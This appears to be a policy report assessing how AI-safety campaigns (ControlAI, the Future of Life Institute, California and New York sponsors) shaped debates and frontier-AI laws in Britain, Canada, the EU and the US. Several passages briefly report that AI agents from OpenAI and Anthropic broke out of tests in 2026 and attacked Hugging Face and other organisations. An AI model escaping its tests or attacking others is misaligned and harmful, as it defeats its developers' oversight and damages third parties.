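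Half of the eight are hard to compare with it. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign collected pledges from local councillors, for example, and Greenpeace collected them from voters. Three are closer. Zero Hour asks lawmakers to back a climate and nature bill, the People's Pledge wanted a referendum on membership of the European Union, and Friends of the Earth's Big Ask wanted a climate law. Dividing the assessment's totals by the length of each campaign gives these rates:

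| Campaign | Lawmakers signed | Months | Lawmakers per month | MPs per month | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI (2024) | 125 | 16 | 7.8 | about 2.9 | about 3 |
| Zero Hour (2020) | 246 | about 66 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge (2011) | 87 | about 12 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 3–5 |
| Big Ask (2005) | 412 | 42 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 10–20 |

ControlAI does well in the fourth column partly because its total includes peers and devolved members, whereas the People's Pledge and the Big Ask counted only MPs. Counting only MPs, it was no faster than Zero Hour and much slower than the other two. The assessment counts sixteen months from December 2024, but García Martínez says the briefings and requests for signatures began in September 2024. Counting from then lowers ControlAI's overall rate to about six a month.

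There is a stronger case that ControlAI's campaign was efficient than that it was fast. Friends of the Earth had well over 100 employees and mobilised around 200,000 people to write to their MPs, while ControlAI had about three people working on Parliament and no contacts there. ControlAI's subject was also much less familiar than climate change or Europe.

But the authors rated familiarity and difficulty themselves, and some of the ratings are questionable. They rate ControlAI's request as highly demanding, although the government had already promised to do what it asks. They rate the Big Ask's request as moderately to highly demanding, yet describe signing its parliamentary motion as a low-commitment act. They also recommend that donors give ControlAI more money. Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI commented on the draft. They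 disclose this and invite criticism.

An election can quickly make even an accurate count of supporters out of date. The Conservative Environment Network had more than 130 MPs at its peak and 49 after the 2024 election. ControlAI's count of 125 supporters dates from two days before elections in Scotland and Wales.

The assessment also shows that ControlAI had little access to ministers. Between late 2024 and late 2025, ministers recorded at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and roughly one with ControlAI. The assessment acknowledges that this is not a fair comparison, because the group concentrates on lawmakers outside the government. But access to ministers still matters, because a bill rarely passes without their support.

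### From signatures to debates

In December 2025 the Labour MP Alex Sobel called for an international prohibition on superintelligence in the LabourList article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). He supported it with statements from the companies building the technology, citing OpenAI's position that nobody should deploy superintelligence without being able to control it and their chief executives' 2023 warning.

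Members of the House of Lords debated the subject twice the next month. On 8 January, a peer asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). On 29 January, in a debate about an international moratorium, a Labour peer who professed to be "no Luddite" praised Britain for ranking third in the world for AI investment, then turned to the "huge risks" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Between the debates, another question to ministers quoted warnings from the head of MI5 and from the AI Security Institute (Westminster Brief).

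Miotti writes that ControlAI "led to" the two debates. The requests of 8 January closely match ControlAI's programme, but the peer who made them described a lifelong interest in the subject, which began with a book called *The Silicon Idol*, and had first spoken about it decades earlier. ControlAI may have given this peer an occasion to speak, but the peer's conviction did not come from the group. Other campaigners were also active, and the MP who opened a Commons debate on AI safety in December 2025 thanked PauseAI for its help, according to Westminster Brief.

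Ministers conceded little. In a written answer on 19 January, Kanishka Narayan declined to give a timetable for an AI bill, saying the government "does not speculate on legislation". On 3 February a minister told the Lords that the government would legislate "where necessary" without stifling innovation (Parallel Parliament).

### The "kill switch" amendment

In March 2026 Sobel and other MPs proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and the Welsh nationalist party Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. Computer Weekly described it as a "kill switch".

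A minister could gain the emergency power to shut down a data centre or the AI systems it runs. The minister could use it only if an important network had been compromised, an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and the result risked large-scale disruption or threatened national security or human life. The minister would have to explain the decision to Parliament within seven days, and the company could appeal to the High Court. The government would also report every six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligent AI. The full text is in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

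The emergency power is narrower than the nickname "kill switch" suggests, because it applies only to AI systems that are available to many people in Britain or to essential services. A model still in testing would apparently not be covered, even though the agents that attacked Hugging Face that July had escaped from a test. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the text may be the first legal definition of superintelligence, but the relevant phrase appears only in the list of subjects for the six-monthly reports.

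The Commons debated Sobel's amendment with many others on 16 June. MPs voted on three of the others, rejected all three, and then passed the bill, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. They did not vote on Sobel's, so the campaign got its words onto the parliamentary record but did not find out how many MPs would vote for them.

### A bill to ban superintelligence

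Sobel introduced a much stronger measure on 8 September. ControlAI wrote it, as MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reports. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in Britain, and would create powers to monitor and restrict work that could lead to it. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* adds that offenders could face large fines or prison, and that the government would have to seek a worldwide ban.

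The draft defines superintelligence as systems that could seriously damage British security because they can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities in charge. This definition avoids having to measure whether a machine is cleverer than people, a problem that the 2025 open statement left unsolved. But a regulator would still have to judge what a system could do before anyone had built it.

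Sobel told MPs that nobody knows how to keep such a system under human control, and that Britain needed to "take back control", the pro-Brexit slogan. In the passages that Pinsent Masons quotes, he based his argument on national security and did not mention competition between companies. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who helps lead the AI campaign, does use the race argument. She told Ahmed that leading companies "are racing towards superintelligence" while admitting that it could threaten humanity. But she also wants serious investment in Britain's own AI, which could add another competitor.

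Sobel introduced his bill under a procedure that lets an MP make a short speech for a new law. Such bills very rarely pass, because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support. On the day he introduced it, the government said a ban was not the "right approach", though it was exploring narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

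Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, lists Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, and 15 former ministers among the signers. The signers made up about 5 percent of Parliament, which is a better measure of support for a ban than the 125 signatures on the earlier statement. Many of them had enough experience of government to understand what the request involved.

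Narayan, by then AI minister with a seat at cabinet, gave a different reason for refusing. At Labour's autumn conference he said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build one and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model. He did not want "a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026) consulted a lawyer, John Buyers, for *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, and Buyers thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from its owners, which is different from being banned from training. A shortage of data centres is not a ban either, since a company could build more.

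### What Burnham took up

On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction. He promised to put AI safety at the top of the G20 agenda and called for international agreement on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and preventing misuse. He also created a cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair.

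Campaigners had asked for some of this. In a July article for PoliticsHome, Sobel urged the government to make AI safety part of the G20 presidency and described himself as part of ControlAI's coalition. The September letter repeated the request, and Burnham announced his G20 plans at the party conference soon afterwards. But he did not propose a ban, and an incoming G20 president has to choose priorities anyway.

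In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office attributes Burnham's concern to conversations with the AI Security Institute and the leaders of AI companies, and does not mention ControlAI or Sobel's bill. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quotes a letter in which the institute's leaders warned him that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, although they said they were highly uncertain. Burnham had spoken to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis two days before he appeared in front of the committee. Ministers were also thinking about a recent cyberattack on the welfare department, which Burnham believed AI tools had made possible.

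The omission does not prove that the campaign had no influence, because a government has reasons to credit its own experts and leave out a group whose bill it has just rejected. Ministers may have felt safer talking about loss of control because more than 100 lawmakers had already done so. Still, the documents link Burnham's announcement more directly to the institute that Sunak founded in 2023 than to ControlAI's briefings.

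### Canada

ControlAI has repeated the method in Canada with one staff member, who met about 100 lawmakers in about nine months, according to lgonza and the co-author. The group then began a campaign there to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and more than 30 MPs and senators have joined it. That is about 7 percent of the Canadian Parliament, slightly more than the share of Westminster that signed the September letter. Canadian lawmakers were therefore at least as willing as British ones to support a ban, even though ControlAI had worked there for much less time.

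Canadian parliamentarians also held a series of hearings on AI risk and superintelligence, where Miotti testified with a colleague from ControlAI. He lists other witnesses, including Malo Bourgon of MIRI, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger, who initiated the 2023 extinction statement. Lawmakers therefore heard from several of the organisations behind the open letters. But Miotti names the witnesses who share his concerns, so his list does not show what other testimony the committee heard or how its members weighed the evidence.

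His claim that ControlAI's work led to the hearings could be checked against records of which member proposed them, whether that member had met ControlAI's staff beforehand, and who suggested the witnesses. The claim would be fairly strong if the group had recently briefed that member and the proposal used the group's language. If the committee had planned its study earlier, ControlAI might have influenced only the choice of witnesses, which would still be a considerable result for one employee.

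## Case histories of laws in Europe and the American states

Campaigners in Britain and Canada have won signatures, debates and hearings, but not yet a law. Legislators in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable AI models, and those laws can be compared with what campaigners asked for.

### How to trace a demand into a law

Political scientists use process tracing to study the causes of a single event. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, describes it as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence, often in chronological order. To trace a law, a researcher finds the first text that contains a demand, follows the wording through drafts and amendments, and tries to identify who wanted each change. The researcher also has to ask what legislators would have done if nobody had campaigned.

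Collier sets out four tests, which differ in how much they prove:

- A straw in the wind fits an explanation but proves little. A campaign group's praise for a new law is an example.
- An explanation has to pass a hoop test to survive. If a group caused a clause, it must have asked for it before the clause appeared.
- A smoking gun is hard to explain in any other way, but its absence proves little. An email in which a group sent a legislator the exact wording would qualify.
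- Doubly decisive evidence confirms one explanation and rules out the others. Evaluators rarely have it, according to BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods.

Some invented probabilities show how the tests differ. Suppose researchers initially think a group is as likely as not to have caused a clause. They would find the email 30 percent of the time if the group caused the clause, and 3 percent of the time if it did not. Finding the email raises the probability that the group was responsible to 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.03), or 91 percent. Failing to find it lowers the probability only to 0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.97), or 42 percent.

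Failing a hoop test, by contrast, weakens a hypothesis much more than passing one strengthens it. Suppose the group's demand would predate the clause 99 percent of the time if the group caused the clause, and 60 percent of the time if it did not. If the probability that the group caused the clause starts at 50 percent, finding that the demand came first raises it only to 62 percent, while finding that the demand came later cuts it to about 2 percent.

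In a 2019 note to his article, Collier adds that rival explanations can be true at the same time. A campaign group may supply a clause, a sympathetic legislator may introduce it, and a company may decide not to fight it.

### The EU before ChatGPT

The European Commission's draft AI Act, proposed in April 2021, classified AI systems by their intended use, with the strictest duties for "high-risk" uses such as sorting job applications. The Next Web's *EU rules on AI must do more to protect human rights* (2023) points out that the draft did not mention general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different tasks. A developer with no particular use in mind could therefore escape most of the duties.

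The Future of Life Institute published a position paper on the draft that August. Slovenia, which then chaired the negotiations among member states, soon added an article on general-purpose systems, but mainly to exempt their developers from the Act's heavier duties. In May 2022 the institute proposed its own articles in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act*. These would have required developers to assess foreseeable misuse, check regularly for new risks, give safety information to companies that build on their systems, and pass an assessment involving an outside body before going to market.

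The institute argued for these articles on the grounds that one flaw in a general-purpose system could spread to hundreds of products, and that small European firms would have to answer for mistakes made by large American ones, not by describing a race or the end of humanity. Its examples included anti-Muslim bias, leaked personal data and a chatbot that told someone to commit suicide. It also cited a warning from ALLAI, a group that promotes responsible AI, that leaving developers out could put Europe at a competitive disadvantage to the US and China.

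Ten civil society organisations signed a letter making the same demand in October 2022, according to Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022). They included European Digital Rights and Access Now, both from the digital rights side of the movement. By early December the member states had agreed on a position that would put some duties on developers of general-purpose systems.

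The campaigners made their demand well before ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, so they pass the hoop test. But the institute itself noted that Axel Voss, a German conservative member of the European Parliament, had already suggested a version of one of its articles.

### What the pause letter changed in Brussels

In April 2023, three weeks after the pause letter, 12 members of the Parliament replied with *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023). They came from five political groups and included the two lead negotiators on the Act, Dragoş Tudorache and Brando Benifei. They disagreed with some of the letter's "more alarmist statements" but agreed with its core message that powerful AI needed significant political attention. They promised rules "specifically tailored to foundation models" (the large models on which developers build many products) and called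 for a global summit.

Few documents link a campaign text so directly to the people writing a law. But the members did not endorse a pause or mention competition between companies. They wrote that recent advances had led them to "pause and reflect on" their own work, and gave the public release of powerful AI as the reason before turning to the institute's letter.

The letter probably strengthened a decision that ChatGPT had already made likely. Its organisers could still count this as a success, since Max Tegmark said a key goal had been to "mainstream the conversation" about regulation (China Daily, 2023). That month the AI Now Institute and the Mozilla Foundation also called for the Act to cover general-purpose models throughout their development and use, and AI Now's Amba Kak wanted the law to treat them as high-risk (Mozilla Foundation).

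### What developers asked for

Developers' lobbying is better documented. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on documents obtained under freedom of information rules. In September 2022 OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system". The company asked them to drop an amendment that would have classed systems as high-risk if their output could pass for human work. It also wanted exceptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions.

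The Parliament's June 2023 version did not contain the amendment or treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. Daniel Leufer of Access Now said that a new exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

The match between OpenAI's written request and the later change is strong evidence of influence, but Microsoft and Google had lobbied in the same direction, so the change cannot be credited to OpenAI alone. The Parliament also created separate duties for foundation models, which campaigners had wanted. These included risk assessments and disclosure of copyrighted training data. OpenAI told Perrigo that it supported the new category.

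The last round of negotiations, between the Parliament, the Commission and the member states, began that summer. In *FLI Position Paper*, Brakel and Uuk (2023) cited warnings from AI pioneers to argue for a strong Act, and said that investment in computing power, data and talent, rather than regulation, would decide the future of European AI. A coalition of 150 NGOs, including Amnesty International, asked for bans on biometric surveillance and for stronger individual rights. But more than 160 executives warned that the Act would "jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty", The Next Web reported.

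The executives also appealed to a race, but while campaigners cite competition as a reason for rules, the companies argued that Europe should have fewer of them because it was behind.

In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties on foundation models with what Agence Europe called "mandatory self-regulation", based on a code of conduct. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, attributes their position mainly to two start-ups, France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha. Mistral had 22 employees, but one of its lobbyists, Cédric O, was a former French digital minister. Aleph Alpha met ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023. In its lobbying papers, the company insisted that the law should regulate uses of AI and not the models, and the German government took the same position.

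In *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, Wang (2025) asks why EU lawmakers resisted large American companies until June 2023 and then gave way by December. He argues that European start-ups had better access to their governments, that officials trusted their technical information more, and that the start-ups shared the EU's wish for technological independence.

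The French and German governments might have protected their start-ups without any lobbying. In April 2023, before most of Aleph Alpha's meetings, officials in Germany's economy ministry were advising it to make itself "visible" in AI. Not all non-profits wanted strict rules. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* notes that LAION, a German non-profit that supports open-source AI, also lobbied on the Act.

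According to a contributor to *Verfassungsblog*, a website on constitutional law, the compromise of December 2023 set minimum standards for all general-purpose models and stricter rules for those with systemic risk. The final Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

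Several of these duties resemble those in the institute's 2022 draft, but any lawyer familiar with product safety might have proposed them. The institute's most distinctive request, an outside assessment before sale, is missing. Without the campaigners, the EU would probably still have written some rules for general-purpose AI after ChatGPT, but it would have started later and with less material to work from.

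### Delay and enforcement

Companies kept lobbying after the Act became law. In a report, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl accused the large technology companies of trying to weaken the code of practice that explains how developers can comply, according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions*.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Siemens, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year delay to the AI Act's rules on both high-risk uses and general-purpose models. Kroet reported in *Privacy, consumer groups warn against delays and backtracking on AI Act* that more than 50 organisations replied that the EU should not use "simplification" as a cover for deregulation.

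The companies got half of what they wanted. The duties on general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2025, but in July 2026 the EU published an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Cuatrecasas, 2026), that delayed the high-risk rules. It postponed most of them from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into products to August 2028. It also gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

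The rules on frontier models went ahead while the rules on hiring and other everyday uses were delayed. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the official reason for the delay was that companies needed technical standards and guidelines before they could comply. People who think that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms might still see the different treatment as confirmation.

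Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026). In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information, after agents from both companies had broken out of tests that summer and attacked other organisations. By early December it was still assessing the replies and preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January, according to Stanciuc (2026).

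The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and both companies' agents escaped during tests. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers therefore doubt that the Commission has the power to act. Stanciuc's article also gives the opposing view, that the escapes could count as a failure to assess risk. The exemption matters for the race argument because a company in a hurry may take its biggest risks before it has anything to sell. Campaigners had not foreseen this problem either. The institute's 2022 draft would have required the outside assessment only before a product reached the market or entered service.

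In November 2026 The Future Society and two other non-profits wrote to EU leaders, asking them to enforce the rules fully and build the capacity to check what developers say about themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises their letter and a Financial Times report on the EU's renewed push for a global agreement. According to that report, EU officials have been warning that fierce competition leads developers to release powerful models without enough safety testing. European officials have taken up the race argument in diplomacy three years after legislators left it out of their reply to the pause letter.

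### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, can be traced to three outside sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, and Economic Security California Action, a group concerned with economic power.

The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would need a written safety protocol and the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" (quoted in Digital Trends). Before releasing it, the developer would have to assess whether it could cause mass casualties or comparable harm, and withhold it if the risk was unreasonable. The bill also required annual independent audits and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. It protected whistleblowers and let the state's attorney general sue companies that broke the rules (CFO Dive).

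In July, Anthropic said it would support the bill if Wiener changed it. It objected to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and to lawsuits over inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred. In August, Wiener dropped the agency and the criminal penalties for perjury, and restricted lawsuits before harm. He said he had accepted several of Anthropic's proposals. The company's request, the changes and Wiener's explanation all agree, which is strong evidence that Anthropic influenced the bill.

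Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Google, Meta and OpenAI still opposed it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). OpenAI argued that rules on frontier models should come from the federal government. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9.

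Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone used a model for risky purposes. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security".

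Newsom's veto message did not respond to the argument that competition makes developers careless. The word "race" appears in it once, in the phrase "we race to regulate a technology still in its infancy". Michigan Public (2024) placed the veto in the context of a global AI race, but Newsom wrote only about California's lead and the harm to innovation.

In a line-by-line reply, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the bill mostly required a company to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it. That description fits the law Newsom signed a year later fairly well.

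### SB 53 and the governor's experts

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that leading researchers would help the state develop new safeguards. Campaigners had reason to expect little from the group because one member, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed the bill and ran an AI company that had raised $230 million (Fortune, 2024).

The group published its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that the state collect incident reports and protect whistleblowers, and that outsiders assess risks. It did not endorse any bill, but most of these measures had been in SB 1047.

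Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, with Encode and Economic Security California Action again among the sponsors. At first the bill dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing project. He added the duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents in July, weeks after the experts' report.

The order of events suggests that the ideas came from SB 1047 and the report determined which of them could come back. Newsom set up the group because he had vetoed the sponsors' bill, so there would probably have been no report without their failed campaign. Encode and its allies can fairly claim part of the credit for the report, although one of their opponents helped write it.

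Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law covers the risk that a model will evade its developer's control. It leaves out SB 1047's shutdown requirement, annual audits and ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but Wiener removed them before the final vote, even though the experts had spoken well of outside assessment.

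The strictest duties in SB 53 apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took an enormous amount of computation to train. If Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 mainly because it concentrated on the largest models, he would have had the same reason to veto SB 53. The experts may have changed his mind, since they accepted computation as a first filter when combined with other measures. A simpler explanation is that SB 53 imposed lighter duties than SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before he signed it. OpenAI did not, but it had asked Newsom to let companies meet California's requirements by following the EU's code of practice, which was a request for consistent rules rather than no rules.

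### New York's RAISE Act

Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who wrote the RAISE Act, made the race argument more openly than any other legislator in these cases. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, he imagines a company that loses customers to a faster rival and, to keep up, cuts its safety testing from six months to three, then to two, then to one.

As a remedy, Bores proposes a minimum standard for everyone, citing cybersecurity as a precedent. New York requires companies that hold personal data to take reasonable precautions, and the attorney general can sue those that do not. Bores points out that financial firms did not leave for Delaware when the state imposed such rules on them in 2017. The comparison shows that companies can operate under a minimum standard, but it is weaker evidence about AI developers, who can move more easily than a bank with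 New York customers and who face rivals abroad.

Both houses passed the bill in June 2025, with nearly every Democrat and most Republicans in favour. It applied to companies that spend over $100 million training the most capable models. They would have to publish and follow a safety plan and disclose serious incidents. They could not release a model if their own tests showed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

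Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December, after the legislature's leaders had agreed to change it. In New York, a governor can negotiate amendments before signing a bill, and the legislature passes them afterwards. The amended law closely follows California's SB 53. It applies to developers with over $500 million in revenue and no longer bans the release of unreasonably dangerous models. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

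The ban on releasing dangerous models, which was removed, was the clause that best fitted Bores's argument. It would have bound both the careless and the careful company in his example. Under a duty to publish a plan, the careless company can comply by publishing a plan for three months of testing and following it.

### Audits in Illinois

Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Most of the law resembles California's and takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits begin in 2028.

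Campaigners have long called for outside checks in their texts. The Future of Life Institute included an outside assessment in its 2022 draft for the EU, and the sponsors of SB 1047 put annual audits into their bill. The audit clause in Illinois's SB 315 could therefore have come from campaigners, which is enough to pass a hoop test, but auditors, academics and California's expert group also favoured outside checks. Early drafts of SB 315 and the names of the people who supplied the clause would be much better evidence of its origin.

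The July attack on Hugging Face probably did not prompt the clause. The governor signed the bill that month, but Illinois legislators normally finish their regular session by the end of May, so they had probably settled the text before OpenAI disclosed the attack.

### What became law

| Demand | EU AI Act | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
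| Safety testing | Required for the riskiest models | Required before release | Developers publish their own approach and must follow it | As in SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 |
| Incident reports | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Similar to SB 53 |
| Independent audits | None required, but the Commission can evaluate models | Annual | None | None | Annual, from 2028 |
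| Liability | Fines; the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability | State could sue over harm | Fines for breaking the law's own rules | Fines for breaking the law's own rules | Not a main provision |
| Pause | None, but the Commission can restrict sales | None, but developers must be able to shut models down | None | None | None |

The laws reflect campaigners' belief that rules should bind all the leading companies, and their concern about catastrophe. Campaigners' central claim, that competition makes developers careless, has had much less effect on the duties the laws impose. None of the laws limits how fast a company may develop AI or sets a minimum time for testing.

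In 2026, almost two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, partly because its rivals had made no such promise. The law allows a developer to change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and explains why. Disclosure makes a race to the bottom easier to see, and embarrassment may slow it, but a company willing to explain itself can still lower its standards to match a competitor's.

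### Rival explanations

Legislators' sympathy helps explain why bills passed, but not why they were weakened. Voss, Wiener and Bores were all willing to act, and Bores had a background in computer science. In California, large majorities voted for SB 1047 without a disaster to prompt them. The same legislature passed a much weaker law a year later, though its members had probably not become less concerned in the meantime.

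Events mattered most in the EU, where the release of ChatGPT turned an argument about one article into the main dispute over the AI Act. They explain less in the American states, where no single accident preceded SB 53 or the RAISE Act, though models were improving quickly the whole time.

The developers' acceptance of lighter rules best fits the content of the laws. The clauses that companies resisted, such as outside assessment in Europe and lawsuits before any harm had occurred in California, were mostly dropped or narrowed. The laws kept the duty to publish a safety framework, which the leading developers had already written voluntarily. Mistral's chief executive called the final EU Act "perfectly manageable", and Aleph Alpha's founder said it was fine.

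But acceptance does not explain why companies faced any rules. They may have settled for SB 53 because SB 1047 had needed only the governor's signature to become law. If so, the campaigners' defeat in 2024 made the lighter law look like a reasonable compromise, and the two explanations support each other. Lobbyists' internal advice to the companies from 2024 and 2025 would show whether the companies feared a second SB 1047.

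The Illinois audits fit this account less well, because they impose a cost that developers had avoided elsewhere. But no developer has to pay for an audit until 2028, which gives the companies more than a year to seek changes and gives Congress time to override the state laws.

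## The United States Congress and the rival argument about China

Congress could override state laws on frontier AI, and some of the largest developers want it to. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that in March 2025 Google called for federal preemption of state laws that affect frontier models, and OpenAI warned that state rules might damage American competitiveness and national security. Both companies cited competition with China. Campaigners who warn Congress that the AI race is dangerous therefore compete with lobbyists who argue that the United States has to win it.

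### What senators heard in 2023 and 2024

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024 under Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut. The recordings total 15 hours and feature 21 witnesses.

Leach first listed each witness's employer and the interest the witness represented, then looked for recurring ideas in the testimony, marking passages of about three lines each. This method, thematic analysis, relies on the researcher's interpretation. Unlike the content analyses of newspapers, it does not count how often each idea appears. Leach also worked alone, so nobody checked whether another reader would have found the same themes.

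According to Leach, company witnesses and senators both assumed that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop its development, and that American companies were building it in line with American values and interests. Leach calls the last assumption "AI nationalism".

Senators repeated some of the witnesses' claims without their caveats. At the first hearing, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI might one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems could not do so. At the second, Blumenthal mentioned curing cancer as one of AI's "enormously productive uses" and left out the caveat.

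Blumenthal also told that hearing, in July 2023, that he did not expect a pause. He compared AI development to a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers. Two of the three witnesses, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the pause letter. Blumenthal took the gold rush as a sign that a pause was unrealistic, although his description is much like the account of the company race that campaigners give as the reason to demand one.

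Leach argues that the industry shaped how senators understood AI, and says its representatives made up the overwhelming majority of witnesses. The appendix shows a more mixed group. Eight witnesses represented technology companies, and two had both academic and industry roles. Three others, including a former OpenAI employee, testified at the last hearing as insiders. The rest were four academics, three people from the media business and a state official. No witness represented the groups that organised the open letters.

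The order of the quotations is a bigger problem for the claim about influence. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that nobody could put the AI genie back in the bottle. William Dally of the chip maker Nvidia, whom Leach quotes using the same metaphor, did not testify until the third. Senator Chris Coons also raised his concern about Chinese values in AI at the first hearing, before either company witness whom Leach quotes on foreign rivalry had testified. The senators may have picked up these ideas from earlier lobbying, but the hearings cannot show that they did.

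### How "race" came to mean China

In 2023 a senator compared the competition between companies to a gold rush. By May 2025 the rivalry with China dominated the discussion. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, held a hearing that month called "Winning the AI Race". He said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, also said she wanted to win against China. Altman, who had told senators two years earlier that his industry could "cause significant harm to the world", now asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", Abiri reports.

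The argument about China is older than ChatGPT. Transformer dates American alarm to 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The following year, while testifying to the Senate about a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned that limits on innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, called for more military spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. The Biden administration responded to the fear of China by restricting chip exports, and the Trump administration has used the same fear to argue for fewer rules at home.

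Companies helped spread the idea, but *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of academic and policy writing, attributes it largely to officials and commentators who came to see AI as a national security issue. This evidence consists of examples and interpretations, so it shows that the China meaning of "AI race" became prominent in Washington, but not exactly when.

### The case against slowing down alone

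A serious argument lies behind Cruz's slogan. AI may give great military and economic power to the country that first builds systems as capable as people. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, summarises the view in Washington that whoever gets there first "wins a permanent strategic advantage". An American law requiring tests, audits and waiting periods would slow developers in America but not in China. If America's lead is small, China would then overtake it, and a one-party state would decide how the most powerful technology in the world is used.

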